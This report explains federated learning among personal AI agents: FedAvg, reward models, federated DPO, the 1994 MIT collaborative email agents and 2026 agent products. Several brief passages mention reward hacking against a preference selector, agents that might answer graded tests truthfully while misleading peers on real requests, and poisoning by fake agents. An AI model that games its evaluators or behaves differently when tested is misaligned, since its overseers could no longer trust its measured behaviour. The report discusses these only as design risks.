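# Federated networks of personal AI agents that share learned preferences

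## What is a network of personal agents that share preferences, and does one exist?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user and keeps a lasting record of that user's preferences. It answers email, books trains, and remembers that its user dislikes early departures. In a federated network of personal agents, many such systems contribute part of what they have learned to a shared pool, and each draws on the pool when it serves its own user. A new agent could then handle situations on its first day that thousands of other users have already met. The network is called "federated" because the agents share what they learn while the raw data (messages, calendars, purchases) stays with the person it came from.

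Such a network needs personal agents, a channel for sending information from each agent to the others, and a shared resource built from that information. The shared resource can be a collective model, a shared memory, or both. Many personal agents help train a collective model, and each of them then uses it. A shared memory is a store of written notes or procedures that many agents can read and add to.

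### One preference on its way from Ana to Tom

Suppose Ana asks her agent when the next train to Bristol leaves and gets four paragraphs. She types "shorter, please" and accepts the one-line answer that follows. Her agent now has a note, "Ana prefers short answers", and a record that she chose the one-line answer over the four paragraphs for that question. Records like the second one, which show which of two or more responses or actions a user preferred, are called preference data.

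So far nothing has left Ana's agent. In a network with a collective model, her agent uses the comparison to calculate a small change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and sends that change to a server without sending the conversation. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine Ana's change with changes from many other agents, then sends the updated model to everybody. The next morning, Tom asks his agent how long to boil an egg and gets one line instead of the usual paragraph, though he has never expressed a view on the length of answers.

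Agents can share preferences more directly through a shared memory, which is also easier to inspect. Ana's agent writes an entry such as "for timetable questions, give the departure time and stop". When Tom asks about a train, his agent searches the memory, finds the entry and follows it. Anyone who wonders why Tom's agent now gives such short answers can read the entry, whereas they would learn very little from looking at a change spread over millions of weights.

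Both routes lose the context of Ana's preference. She was standing on a platform with two minutes to spare, and she may like long answers at her desk. Most of the difficulties of these networks arise because Tom's agent receives a guess about Tom based on evidence about Ana. Users disagree about which response is better, which researchers call preference heterogeneity. The usual remedy is personalisation, which means adjusting the collective model to one user after the common training. This can be done with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a large model's behaviour and can stay private to one user. Tom's adapter could make his agent answer in paragraphs again while the collective model remained terse.

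The example also shows how a network can fail. If the taste for brevity spreads until nobody's agent explains anything, the result is homogenisation, a loss of variety across what different users' agents say or do. A firm that profits from hasty purchases might run ten thousand fake agents that all "prefer" short answers. That would be poisoning, the contribution of false or slanted material in order to change a shared model. Or the users who liked long answers may stop correcting their agents, so that the records increasingly favour brevity. The result is collective miscalibration, in which the network's confidence about facts, or about what people want, exceeds its accuracy. Even a correctly learned preference can cause trouble if many agents act on it at once. This isn't a problem with short answers, but it is when agents send more than forty people to the 8.10 train and it has only forty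 free seats.

### Turning choices into scores

A comparison says only that Ana took one answer over another. To use it for answers that nobody has compared yet, developers train a reward model, which scores a response by how well it is predicted to match someone's preferences. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

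P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the one-line answer scores 1.5 and the four-paragraph answer scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that Ana will choose the short answer about 73 times in 100. If the difference were 3, it would predict about 95 times in 100.

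Training reverses this process, starting from the recorded choices and adjusting the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The scores change only a little if Ana picks the short answer, which the model gave a probability of 0.73, and more if she picks the long one, which it gave 0.27. In the usual method, the change is proportional to the probability the model gave the answer she didn't pick, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

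Two properties of the formula matter when agents pool their scores. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 0.73, and a score of 1.5 from Ana's reward model can't be compared with a 1.5 from Tom's unless both models use a common scale. The size of the difference is also ambiguous. It grows when a user chooses consistently, such as by picking short answers every time, but it doesn't show how much the user cares. Someone may care mildly and choose consistently, or care a great deal and choose erratically because the circumstances vary.

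Developers then use the scores to train a language model to write responses that score highly, or have an agent write several drafts and keep the one that scores highest. In a federated network, the reward model can be the collective model.

### Training without collecting the data

Federated learning is training in which the data stay with each participant and only model updates or similar summaries are sent out. The literature calls a participant a client; here a client is one user's agent. The usual alternative is central training, in which a company gathers conversations in its own data centre and trains on them there. Both methods can produce one model shaped by many people, and Tom might notice no difference, but federated learning leaves the raw record of Ana's conversation with her agent. That does not make the arrangement private by itself, since an update computed from a conversation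 can reveal something about it, so designers add protections. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates and never a single one. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what the network releases, which limits what anybody can work out about Ana from the finished model.

### Agents that asked other agents, 1994

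The idea that one person's agent might learn from another's predates the technology that now makes it practical. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Maes, 1994) described "interface agents", programs that actively help a user with computer tasks. These agents would learn from their own user and from agents that assisted other users.

The rival approach at the time was for an engineer to write down everything an assistant should know. Lecture notes on Maes's work from Brandeis University list the objections: it takes an enormous amount of labour, the knowledge stays fixed, and users may not know the limits of a program somebody else wrote. An agent that starts with very little knowledge and learns the rest avoids these problems, provided that the work is repetitive and habits may differ between users. If everyone had the same habits, an engineer could program them once. But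 the more habits differ, the less useful one agent's experience is to another, so sharing makes sense when users' habits differ somewhat but still overlap.

Maes's group at MIT turned to sharing because its agents "were learning the same things independently", as Maes told *Wired* in a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University. For example, they separately learned that messages from mailing lists matter less than personal mail. Maes also said that collaboration had helped the agents learn faster.

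*Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) describes the mechanism. When messages arrive on an email agent's first day, it has no past behaviour from its user to go by, so it sends a description of the situation to other agents and asks what their users would do. Lashkari and colleagues called this "desperation based" communication. The other agents may reply, each with a prediction and a confidence value. According to MIT News (1995), agents could post such queries to their peers on a bulletin board.

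To decide whose advice to trust, an agent kept a trust value between 0 and 1 for each peer in each class of situation, because a peer might predict very well what the user does with mailing-list messages and be useless for everything else. After each prediction, the agent waited to see what its user did. It raised the peer's trust value if the prediction was right and lowered it if the prediction was wrong, with a larger change the more confident the peer had been. Agents could build up these values without waiting for new mail by sending peers old cases, for which they already knew what their user had done, and grading the answers. They could also ask a trusted peer to recommend others.

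When several replies came in, the agent multiplied each peer's confidence by its trust value, added up the products for each proposed action, and took the action with the highest total. Suppose one peer, with trust 0.9 and confidence 0.5, proposes deleting a message, which gives that action a total of 0.45. Two others propose filing it, one with trust 0.5 and confidence 0.6, the other with trust 0.4 and confidence 0.8. Their products add up to 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62, so the agent files the message. The agent gave its final prediction the confidence of the most confident peer that had proposed the chosen action, which in this example is 0.8, from the peer with the lowest trust value. Lashkari and colleagues treated the rule as provisional and were exploring better ones.

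In this design, "trust" was an estimate of how often a peer's prediction would match what the agent's own user did. A peer that was honest and perfectly informed about its own user could still receive a low value if that user had different habits, so the value measured similarity between users at least as much as reliability. Peers also could not tell graded tests from real requests, which would have made it hard for an agent to answer the tests truthfully but mislead its peers on real requests.

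*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) takes up the same question for language models, which tend to follow the majority when they work in groups, even when their peers are unreliable. Its agents again learn which peers to trust, and those that modelled trust more accurately also gave better final answers. That work judges agents by the quality of their answers. Agents that share preferences may have no common answer to converge on, which is why the 1994 agents checked every peer against their own user.

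In the MIT design, each agent kept its own list of peers, and agents exchanged predictions about one situation at a time. The design had no collective model or central store.

### What products do in December 2026

People often confuse three arrangements that have different lasting effects on agents. In central training, a company trains its models on what users say and do, and every user's agent changes with the next version. In task messaging, one person's agent contacts another's to get something done, such as setting a date for dinner, and neither agent need change as a result. In shared learning, what one agent has learned from its user changes how another person's agent acts for its own user. The MIT agents did this, and a federated network would do it on a large scale.

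Large companies now sell personal agents and hope very many people will use them. Meta says it built its agent, Muse, to work for billions of people. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence).

Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that also holds its user's data and login details. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, no other user's agent can reach that machine. A separate program called Sentinel runs beside Muse and must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Muse remembers what matters to its user, who can tell it to forget particular things. Although the agents are isolated from one another, Meta can learn from all of them by default. It lets people opt out of having their interactions train its AI models, and Axios'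 *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Meta can use the queries that go to its models unless the user switches this off.

Meta's launch post describes no feature for messaging between Muses. However, Muse can send email and negotiate for its user, and in doing so it may well be corresponding with another Muse.

OpenAI's Dots are broadly similar. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that they came out on 29 September 2026 with connections to the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can set rules for their dot, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

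The training terms for Dots are less certain. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on content from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. The policy predates Dots and gives ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex as its examples. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* shows that people create a dot through the ChatGPT website, so the same default probably applies, but this is an inference. Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to Barrett (2026) in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. It is also unclear whether one person's dot can write directly to another's, though two dots in the same Slack workspace could perhaps read each other's posts.

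Users' agents do message each other on Instinct, a Spear Street Technology assistant used by text message or WhatsApp, according to users' posts from September 2026 collected in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026). One man wrote that he had asked his Instinct to ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. A woman had hers contact her boyfriend's to plan a surprise. These are anecdotes and can't replace company documentation, but they independently describe the same behaviour. Both are clear cases of task messaging, and nothing in them suggests that the sister's agent later treated her differently or that the brother's agent learned anything more general than a code.

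Hylak worries that the usual controls won't work on such messages. Ordinary software protects data with fixed filters outside the agent's control, so a query for emails returns only the logged-in user's emails. Such filters don't help when an agent with access to everything about its user has to answer someone else's agent. A roommate's agent may reasonably ask whether Hylak has bought dish soap lately, but it should not learn the most embarrassing thing he has ever ordered, even though both answers come from the same list of orders. Hylak argues that asking the user to approve every exchange would not solve this, because people tire of the requests and switch them off. Meta's executives made a similar point to Axios about approvals in Muse, saying that people who must confirm every small step begin to do so by reflex.

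Instinct's data terms in August 2026 were the broadest of the three. ClawBeat's *Instinct's powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use people's material to train AI models. The terms also covered screen captures and keyboard input. Some testers could not at first delete Gmail data that Instinct had indexed. The company may have changed the terms since then, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for their exact wording. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found Instinct extremely useful for email and flights but was still worried about privacy in October.

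| | Muse | Dots | Instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training on user data | Yes, unless the user opts out | Probably, unless the user opts out | Permitted by the terms of August 2026 |
| Task messaging between users' agents | No such feature in the launch post | Not established | Yes, by users' accounts |
| Shared learning between agents | None known | None known | None known |

On this evidence, no federated network of personal agents exists as a consumer product. Central training lets Ana's preference for short answers slightly influence the answers Tom gets, after some delay, but the company holds the conversations and decides what to learn from them. Instinct has a channel between agents, and its users report sending errands through it.

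Meta has announced a version of Muse called Muse Confidential VM, which it aimed to release before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's conversations with Muse, with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could no longer read anything inside it. If Meta still wanted to learn from those users, it would need a method that works without a central copy of their data.

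## How can agents train a common model while their users' data stay put?

Researchers at Google designed the standard method for phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called it federated averaging, or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. If the collective model is a reward model, one round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random sample of agents and sends each of them the current weights.
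2. Each agent trains its copy for a few steps on its own user's preference pairs (two answers, one of which the user chose).
3. Each agent returns its changed weights and the number of pairs it trained on.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting agents with more pairs more heavily. The next round starts from the result.

The average is

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

where w_k is the weight that agent k returns, n_k is its number of pairs, and n is the total number of pairs held by the sampled agents. A real model has millions of weights or more, and the server does the same sum for each.

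### One round with three agents and one weight

For example, a reward model could have a single weight w and give every short answer a score of w and every long answer a score of 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a user picks a short answer over a long one is sigmoid(w). The server sends out w = 0, so the predicted chance starts at 50%.

Each agent takes one training step. It subtracts the predicted share of short choices from its user's actual share and adds the difference to w (with a step size of 1).

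| Agent | Pairs | Short answer chosen | Weight returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 60 | 54 (90%) | 0.4 |
| Tom's | 30 | 9 (30%) | −0.2 |
| Priya's | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 |

The server computes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18. The new model predicts a short choice about 54% of the time, and every agent, including Tom's, receives it.

Central training would have given the same answer. The three users chose the short answer in 68 of their 100 pairs, and 0.68 − 0.50 is also 0.18. With one local step per round, federated averaging matches central training. But it needs a great many rounds, and communication is the main bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and to take part only a few times a day, while charging and on free wi-fi. They therefore let each phone take many steps before replying, which cut the number of rounds by a factor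 of 10 to 100.

Longer local training makes the shared model less accurate when users differ. Suppose each agent trained until its copy matched its own user exactly. Ana's would return 2.20, Tom's −0.85 and Priya's 0. The weighted average is 1.06, which predicts 74% short choices when the true figure is 68%. Further rounds would not help, because each agent would return the same weights again. Real systems stop well before that point, so the error is smaller, but it grows with the number of local steps and with how much users disagree.

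Averaging also works only if the copies start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks was much worse than either when they had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same ones. The broadcast at the start of each round gives every copy the same starting weights.

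FedAvg specifies how to combine the numbers that agents send, but not which numbers they should send. Researchers have tried several options, so far on simulated agents made by dividing up public datasets.

### Sending a reward model

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), clients send the weights of a simplified reward model called a binary selector. The selector takes a question with two answers and outputs "A" or "B" instead of scoring each answer separately. This needs less computation during training, which matters on a phone. Every pair enters the training data twice, with the answers in both orders, so that the selector cannot learn to favour whichever comes first.

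The basic method, FedBis, trains one selector by federated averaging. The server then has a language model write several answers to each of the server's own questions, and uses the selector to pick the better answer in every pair. Finally, it trains the language model on these choices, so the model learns from users' preferences without training on their questions.

A language model trained against a single selector may learn to exploit its mistakes and write answers that the selector favours but people don't, which researchers call reward hacking. FedBiscuit, the extended method, uses a committee of three or five selectors, since it is harder to fool several at once. It works as follows:

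- The server first trains each selector for 50 rounds on random samples of clients, so the selectors come out slightly different.
- It then sends all of them to all clients. Each client measures how badly each selector predicts its user's choices on some pairs it has held back, and reports the errors.
- The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest error. If too many clients want the same one, it moves the surplus to their next-best choice until the groups are equal in size.
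- Each group trains its own selector, and the server repeats the grouping at intervals.
- When the server labels its own pairs, the selectors vote and the majority wins.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries, with 53 annotators as the clients, and on question answering, with 200 clients made from Reddit data. The committee's results were mixed. A language model judged how often summaries by Gemma-2B, a small open model, beat human-written ones. They won 67% of the time before this training and 87% after FedBis with the smallest selector, but only 78% with a committee of three such selectors and 74% with five. With a larger selector, the committee of three did better than the single selector, winning 84% of the time against 77%. Wu and colleagues point out that the summary annotators had met periodically to agree on standards, so the committee had little disagreement to handle.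 In question answering, LLaMA-2-7B beat GPT-4 in 4.8% of cases before training, 5.3% after FedBis and 5.6% with a committee of three. The difference between the two methods is about as large as the error margin on either figure.

### Sending changes to the language model itself

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model, called the reference, and treats any rise in an answer's probability relative to the reference as that answer's score:

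score(answer) = β × log(probability now / probability under the reference)

The full derivation adds a term that depends only on the question. Both answers to a question share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(score(chosen) − score(rejected))

The constant β sets how far a given preference should move the model. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of Ana's one-line answer and halved that of the four-paragraph answer. The difference between the scores is 0.5 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or 0.69, so the model now gives her choice a probability of two in three, up from one in two at the start, when the model and the reference were identical.

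In the federated version, FedDPO, each agent takes a few such steps on its user's pairs and returns the changed language model for averaging. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) gave the first proofs that this process converges, for a simplified type of model. In these proofs, disagreement between users leaves some error that more rounds cannot remove unless the step size also shrinks.

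In the summary test by Wu and colleagues, FedDPO lowered Gemma-2B's win rate from 67% to 49% and left LLaMA-2-7B's at 77%. They attribute this to DPO working best on answers that resemble the model's own. The model wrote the answers used in FedBis, while FedDPO trained on the clients' pairs, which came from elsewhere. If they are right, the result may have little relevance to personal agents, whose users would mostly choose between answers written by their own agents.

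Model size is a harder problem. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) calculate in *Vision Paper* that one full copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes about 280 gigabytes. Every sampled agent would have to upload a copy in every round, so developers usually freeze the large model and train only an adapter. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which agents can send instead of the full model. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, B and A with an inner width of 8 have 12,288 in total, one forty-eighth as many.

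### Averaging the base and keeping the adapter

Jiang and Sarkar (2026) reversed this arrangement in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*. In their method, pFedDPO, the agents train and share the large base model, while each user's adapter stays on that user's device. In every round, an agent downloads the current base, adds its stored adapter, trains both on its user's preference pairs and uploads only the change to the base. Ana's adapter is meant to learn the preferences particular to her, so that her update to the base mostly reflects preferences she shares with others.

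Their theorem limits how steep the loss can still be, on average, over the rounds of training. A slope near zero means that small changes to the base would no longer help much. With F for the average loss when every user's adapter is at its best setting, the bound is

average squared slope of F ≤ 2(F₀ − F\*)/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²Eκ_eff² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S + Cε

F₀ is the loss at the start and F\* the lowest possible. There are R rounds with S agents in each, and each agent takes E local steps of size η. L limits how quickly the loss's slope can change, and ζ² is the noise from training on small batches. The key term, κ_eff², is the disagreement between agents' training directions that the adapters cannot absorb. Cε is the error from adapters that have not yet reached their best setting. Plain FedDPO has the same bound, but with the full disagreement κ² in place of κ_eff² and without Cε, so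 private adapters improve the bound if the disagreement they remove outweighs the error they add.

Jiang and Sarkar show that κ_eff² is approximately no larger than κ², but only if different users' adapters change the model in similar directions, which they may not do. The proof also assumes a simpler kind of model than the transformers that agents run on. Users may dislike the answers even if training reaches a point where the slope of the loss is flat.

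The experiments were small, with five simulated agents holding 120 preference pairs each, a language model of 82 million weights, and 80 rounds. On pairs of Reddit comments, pFedDPO ended with a slope of about 0.02, against 0.2 for plain FedDPO, but it predicted the preferred comment slightly less often (80% of the time against 82%). On dialogues rated by crowdworkers, it did slightly better (about 95% against 92%), although the breakdown by agent puts its average at 90 to 92%. All these figures come from the pairs used to train the agents, so they do not show how well the method predicts new choices. The pairs were also assigned to agents at random, so no agent represented a person with consistent tastes, which is the case the private adapter is meant to handle.

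The method does not reduce the amount of data agents upload. At four bytes per weight, each agent in the experiment would send about 330 megabytes per round, and an agent with a model of 7 billion weights would send 28 gigabytes. Jiang and Sarkar suggest a variant that sends a compressed update to the base and keeps the adapter private, but they have not built it.

### Sending only scores

An agent can also keep its reward model local and share only the scores it produces. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, tried this with models that answer questions about images. The server takes a public question and has its model write several candidate answers. For each candidate, a small network called a router picks the client whose reward model seems best suited to judge it. That client returns one score, and the server trains its model to favour candidates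 that score above their group's average.

To put the scores on a common scale, each client first subtracts the mean of its own scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. If Ana's reward model gives scores around 100 with a spread of 2, her 103 becomes 1.5. If Tom's gives scores around 0 with a spread of 0.5, his 0.75 also becomes 1.5. Without this step, accuracy on the clients' own types of question fell from 80% to 62%.

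With three clients, the method reached that 80%, while averaging the reward models' weights gave 70%, below the starting model's 76%. The clients in this test were question types from a multiple-choice benchmark (diagrams; books, maps and posters; position), and the "preferred" answer was the correct one. The experiment therefore shows that a router can select the right expert, but it doesn't test whether the method can reconcile different tastes.

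Clients that send scores don't have to run the same kind of model, and Lu and colleagues also got the method to work with three different ones. The clients still share some weights, because they train the router together by federated averaging. In this setting, the method also took more traffic than averaging adapters would have, because the server has to send out each image with its candidate answers. A text-only network would avoid most of that traffic, but its agents would have to be online and ready to judge answers whenever the server sent a question.

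### Who connects to whom

All the methods described so far use one central server. The alternatives are a server for each cluster of similar users, a hierarchy of servers, and direct exchange between agents. The comparison below assumes that agents send weights, and is based on how the layouts work, not on a test of all four.

| Layout | Who sees what | Communication | If one node fails |
|---|---|---|---|
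| One server | The server sees each agent's update, unless secure aggregation hides it; agents see the averaged model | One download and one upload per sampled agent per round | Without an agent, the round goes on; without the server, training stops |
| One server per cluster | Each server sees its own group's updates; whoever forms the groups learns which users are alike | The same, plus the cost of regrouping | Without one server, training stops for one group |
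| Hierarchy | Lower servers see their members' updates; the top server sees group averages | The same, plus traffic between the lower servers and the top | Without a lower server, its branch drops out; without the top, groups can train but not share |
| Direct exchange | Neighbours see each other's models; nobody sees them all | One model per neighbour in every exchange | The others carry on, unless the lost agent was the only link between two parts |

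Regrouping clients can require a lot of communication. FedBiscuit runs all its clusters from one server, and each regrouping sends every selector to every client. With 200 clients and five selectors, that takes 1,000 downloads, while an ordinary round with ten clients takes ten downloads and ten uploads. Clustering also may not improve the results. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, found that one common reward model was a better starting point than several cluster models when each client could then fine-tune it sufficiently on its own data.

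A hierarchy of servers gives the same average as one server if each group passes on its number of pairs. In the example with one weight, a lower server would combine Ana's 0.4 and Tom's −0.2 into 0.2, with a count of 90. The top server would then compute 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0, which is 0.18 as before. Long's *The Rise of Federated Intelligence* (2024) proposes a more ambitious hierarchy for personal agents, in which participants share knowledge mainly with similar peers, and very different fields, such as healthcare and banking, have separate common models. The paper is a sketch of a research programme and has no experiments.

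In direct exchange, each agent repeatedly mixes its weights with those of its neighbours and takes a local training step. Suppose the agents of Ana, Tom and Priya all exchange with one another, and each keeps half of its own weight and takes a quarter of each of the others'. After one exchange, their weights of 0.4, −0.2 and 0 become 0.15, 0 and 0.05. Without further training, repeated exchanges would bring all three to 0.067, not 0.18, because this scheme counts every agent equally, even though Ana has 60 pairs and Priya has 10. Jiang also defines the goal of direct exchange as a plain average over agents, and shows that training converges more slowly when the network is poorly connected. More frequent exchange brings the agents' models closer together but uses more traffic. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, treat the number of exchanges and the number of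 local steps as settings to balance.

DPO raises a further difficulty, because its scores depend on the reference model. If agents use different references, they are in effect training towards different goals. A server can send every agent the same reference, but agents without a server have to agree on one. Jiang and colleagues tried this with five simulated agents in a ring, a tiny language model and 120 preference pairs in all. Every four rounds, each agent reset its reference to an average over its neighbourhood. The loss stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, where 0.69 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. It fell to 0.62 when a server reset the reference, and to 0.42 with central training. They suspect that the resets came too early, before the agents' models had settled. A test this small can show that the problem occurs, but not how serious it would be in a large network.

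They also accept that a network with no server has nobody to remove a malicious agent or keep a full record, and they recommend a small group of auditing nodes as a compromise. *Decentralized Architecture for Collaborative AI Agents Sharing Synthesized Knowledge* (Gupta and Tendulkar, 2025) describes a different kind of direct exchange, closer to that of the MIT agents of 1994. In this design, which is not a product, personal agents on users' own devices would send one another summaries of their knowledge instead of weights, with permissions that the users manage.

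### A draft specification

Agents from different companies could train together only if the companies agreed on the details of a round. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) sets out what they would need to agree on. It is an Internet-Draft, the format for submitting proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing. Kale, who works at the network equipment company Cisco, submitted it as an individual, and no part of the IETF has adopted it. The IETF's notice says that people should cite such drafts only as "work in progress". The July 2026 version expires at the start of January 2027.

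Kale had organisations in mind, such as companies that use the same agent service, though a participant may also be a group of devices. The draft splits the server's job into several roles. A coordinator chooses the participants and sends out the model, an aggregation service combines the updates, a privacy accountant tracks how much the training may have revealed so far, and a registry stores each version of the model. One operator may fill several roles, but participants must then trust that operator more.

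Before a round, each participant must be able to read the terms of the task, including what kind of update it will send and how many rounds there will be, and must refuse if the terms conflict with its own rules. It then trains locally, limits the size of its update, adds noise if the task requires it and submits the result. Each update is valid for only one task, round and model version, so nobody can resubmit an old one. If fewer than the minimum number of participants finish (25 in Kale's example), the coordinator must not complete the round, because an average over very few participants can expose what one of them sent. It should delay or cancel the round instead of lowering the minimum.

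The draft also warns of an easy mistake with LoRA adapters. Suppose one agent's adapter is B = 1 and A = 3, and another's is B = 3 and A = 1. Each changes the model by B × A = 3, so the average change should be 3. A server that averages the Bs and the As separately gets 2 for each, and therefore a change of 4. Kale suggests either freezing one of the two matrices for all agents or averaging the products.

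Kale lists three ways to deploy the system: one operator with many customers, several organisations with a shared coordinator, or several organisations with their own coordinators and a shared aggregation service. Even in the third, one service combines all the updates, so the draft doesn't provide for direct exchange between agents. It also doesn't specify a message format, so two companies could both follow the draft and still need to agree on a format before they could train a model together.

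## Can one collective model serve people who want opposite things?

In the earlier reward model with one weight, a short answer scores w and a long answer scores 0. Ana's choices fit a weight of +2, so she picks the short answer 88% of the time. Tom's fit a weight of −2, so he picks it 12% of the time. A model with the average weight, 0, gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, so as it stands it is useless to both of them.

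The collective model is still a good starting point. One local training step, as described earlier, moves Ana's copy from 0 to 0.38 and Tom's to −0.38, so each copy already favors what its user wants.

Now suppose that three users want +2 and only Tom wants −2. The average is +1, so the model predicts a short choice 73% of the time, and Tom's copy starts with the wrong sign. His first step takes it to 0.39, and his second takes it below zero. Each step moves w by the gap between the actual and the predicted share of short choices, which is at most 1, so the delay grows with the distance w has to move. If the majority had pushed the average to +27, Tom's agent would need more than 30 steps to get below zero.

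One collective model can serve people with opposite tastes as a starting point, provided that each agent adapts its copy to its user and the majority hasn't already pulled the model too far toward its own tastes. If people use the model without adapting it, they all get the same result even though they disagree, much as they would after a vote.

### Forty simulated users

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, tested the starting-point idea on a language model with about 500 million weights. They had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 52,000 questions. For half the questions, one answer was elementary and the other was at PhD level. For the rest, only one answer was humorous. Each of 40 simulated clients had a fixed preference for level and for humor, forming four groups, such as "elementary and humorous".

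The clients trained a reward model by federated averaging for 200 rounds, with five clients in each round. Each client then trained its own copy for a few more steps on its own pairs and predicted 50 choices it had held back. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions before and after ten of these steps.

| Starting model | Even groups (10, 10, 10, 10) | Uneven groups (15, 15, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
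| Plain federated averaging | 50.40 → 93.45 | 61.80 → 61.75 |
| Averaging, with groups sampled equally | not needed | 54.95 → 92.35 |
| Central training on everyone's pairs | 50.45 → 52.15 | 59.85 → 60.50 |
| Central training, one model per true group | 92.20 → 91.45 | 92.10 → 91.50 |

When the groups were equal in size, the averaged model started at chance level and ended slightly ahead of the models trained on only one group's preferences. A model trained centrally on the pooled data also started at chance level but hardly improved.

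Kim and colleagues explain the difference by separating the ability to detect humour from the preference for or against it. Every client's model has to detect humour before it can favour or avoid it, so the clients' updates reinforce that ability. Clients disagree about whether to favour humour, and their updates to that preference largely cancel when the server averages the models. Central training mixes the conflicting choices in every batch, so the model never gets a consistent signal for learning either detection or preference.

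The cancelling depends on each client training for a while on its own pairs before the server averages the models. The advantage over central training grew as Kim and colleagues raised the number of local steps per round from 1 to 30, and it largely disappeared when they cut the learning rate to a tenth. When users differ, long local training makes the averaged model less accurate if it is used without further training, but here it made the model a better starting point for adaptation.

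The averaged model stayed close to neutral, as its margins show. A margin is the score of the answer the user chose minus the score of the other answer, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. On the choices the averaged model initially got wrong, the mean margin was −2.34, and ten local steps corrected 92% of these errors. The slope of the loss changed little between steps, so successive steps moved the model in the same direction.

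In the test with uneven groups, 30 clients preferred elementary answers and 10 preferred PhD-level ones. Before local training, the averaged model was about 98% accurate for the group that preferred elementary, humorous answers and about 10% accurate for the group with the opposite tastes. Its wrong predictions had a mean margin of −27.02. Local training moved 97% of them in the right direction but had corrected only 2% after ten steps.

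Kim and colleagues then changed only the sampling. In every round, the server picked one client from each group and a fifth client at random. The mean margin of the wrong predictions shrank to −3.65, and accuracy after ten steps rose to 92.35%.

The trouble may come from one taste having a majority rather than from unequal group sizes. In an earlier test in Kim's dissertation, the groups had 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, and plain averaging still gave the best results after 200 rounds. Those sizes split the clients evenly on both questions, with 20 on each side. In the later test, the groups were just as unequal, but elementary answers had a three-to-one majority.

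### How FedGD finds the groups

A real server doesn't have a list of who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues therefore propose FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), which uses half its rounds to find the groups and the other half to train the model.

In the first phase, the server keeps several trial models and assigns clients to them at random. It samples the groups equally, and each sampled client trains its group's trial model. Every 20 rounds, as in FedBiscuit, each client moves to the trial model that best predicts the client's held-out choices. The server then resets every trial model to a common reference, the plain average of the copies that clients returned in the latest round. Without the reset, a trial model would still reflect training by clients that have since left its group. At the end of the phase, the server fixes the groups and discards the trial models.

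In the second phase, the server trains one new reward model from scratch, because the reference model carries over mistakes from the early groupings. When Kim and colleagues continued from the reference model instead, accuracy after ten steps was 87.95% rather than 94.55% in the test with even groups. To train the new model, the server samples the groups equally, averages the returned copies within each group, and then averages the group results with equal weight. Each client then adapts this model to its own user.

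With four trial models, FedGD recovered the four uneven groups exactly. With only two, it separated users who preferred elementary answers from those who preferred PhD-level ones and did not separate them by humour, but it still reached 91%. Finding the division that has a lopsided majority seems to be enough.

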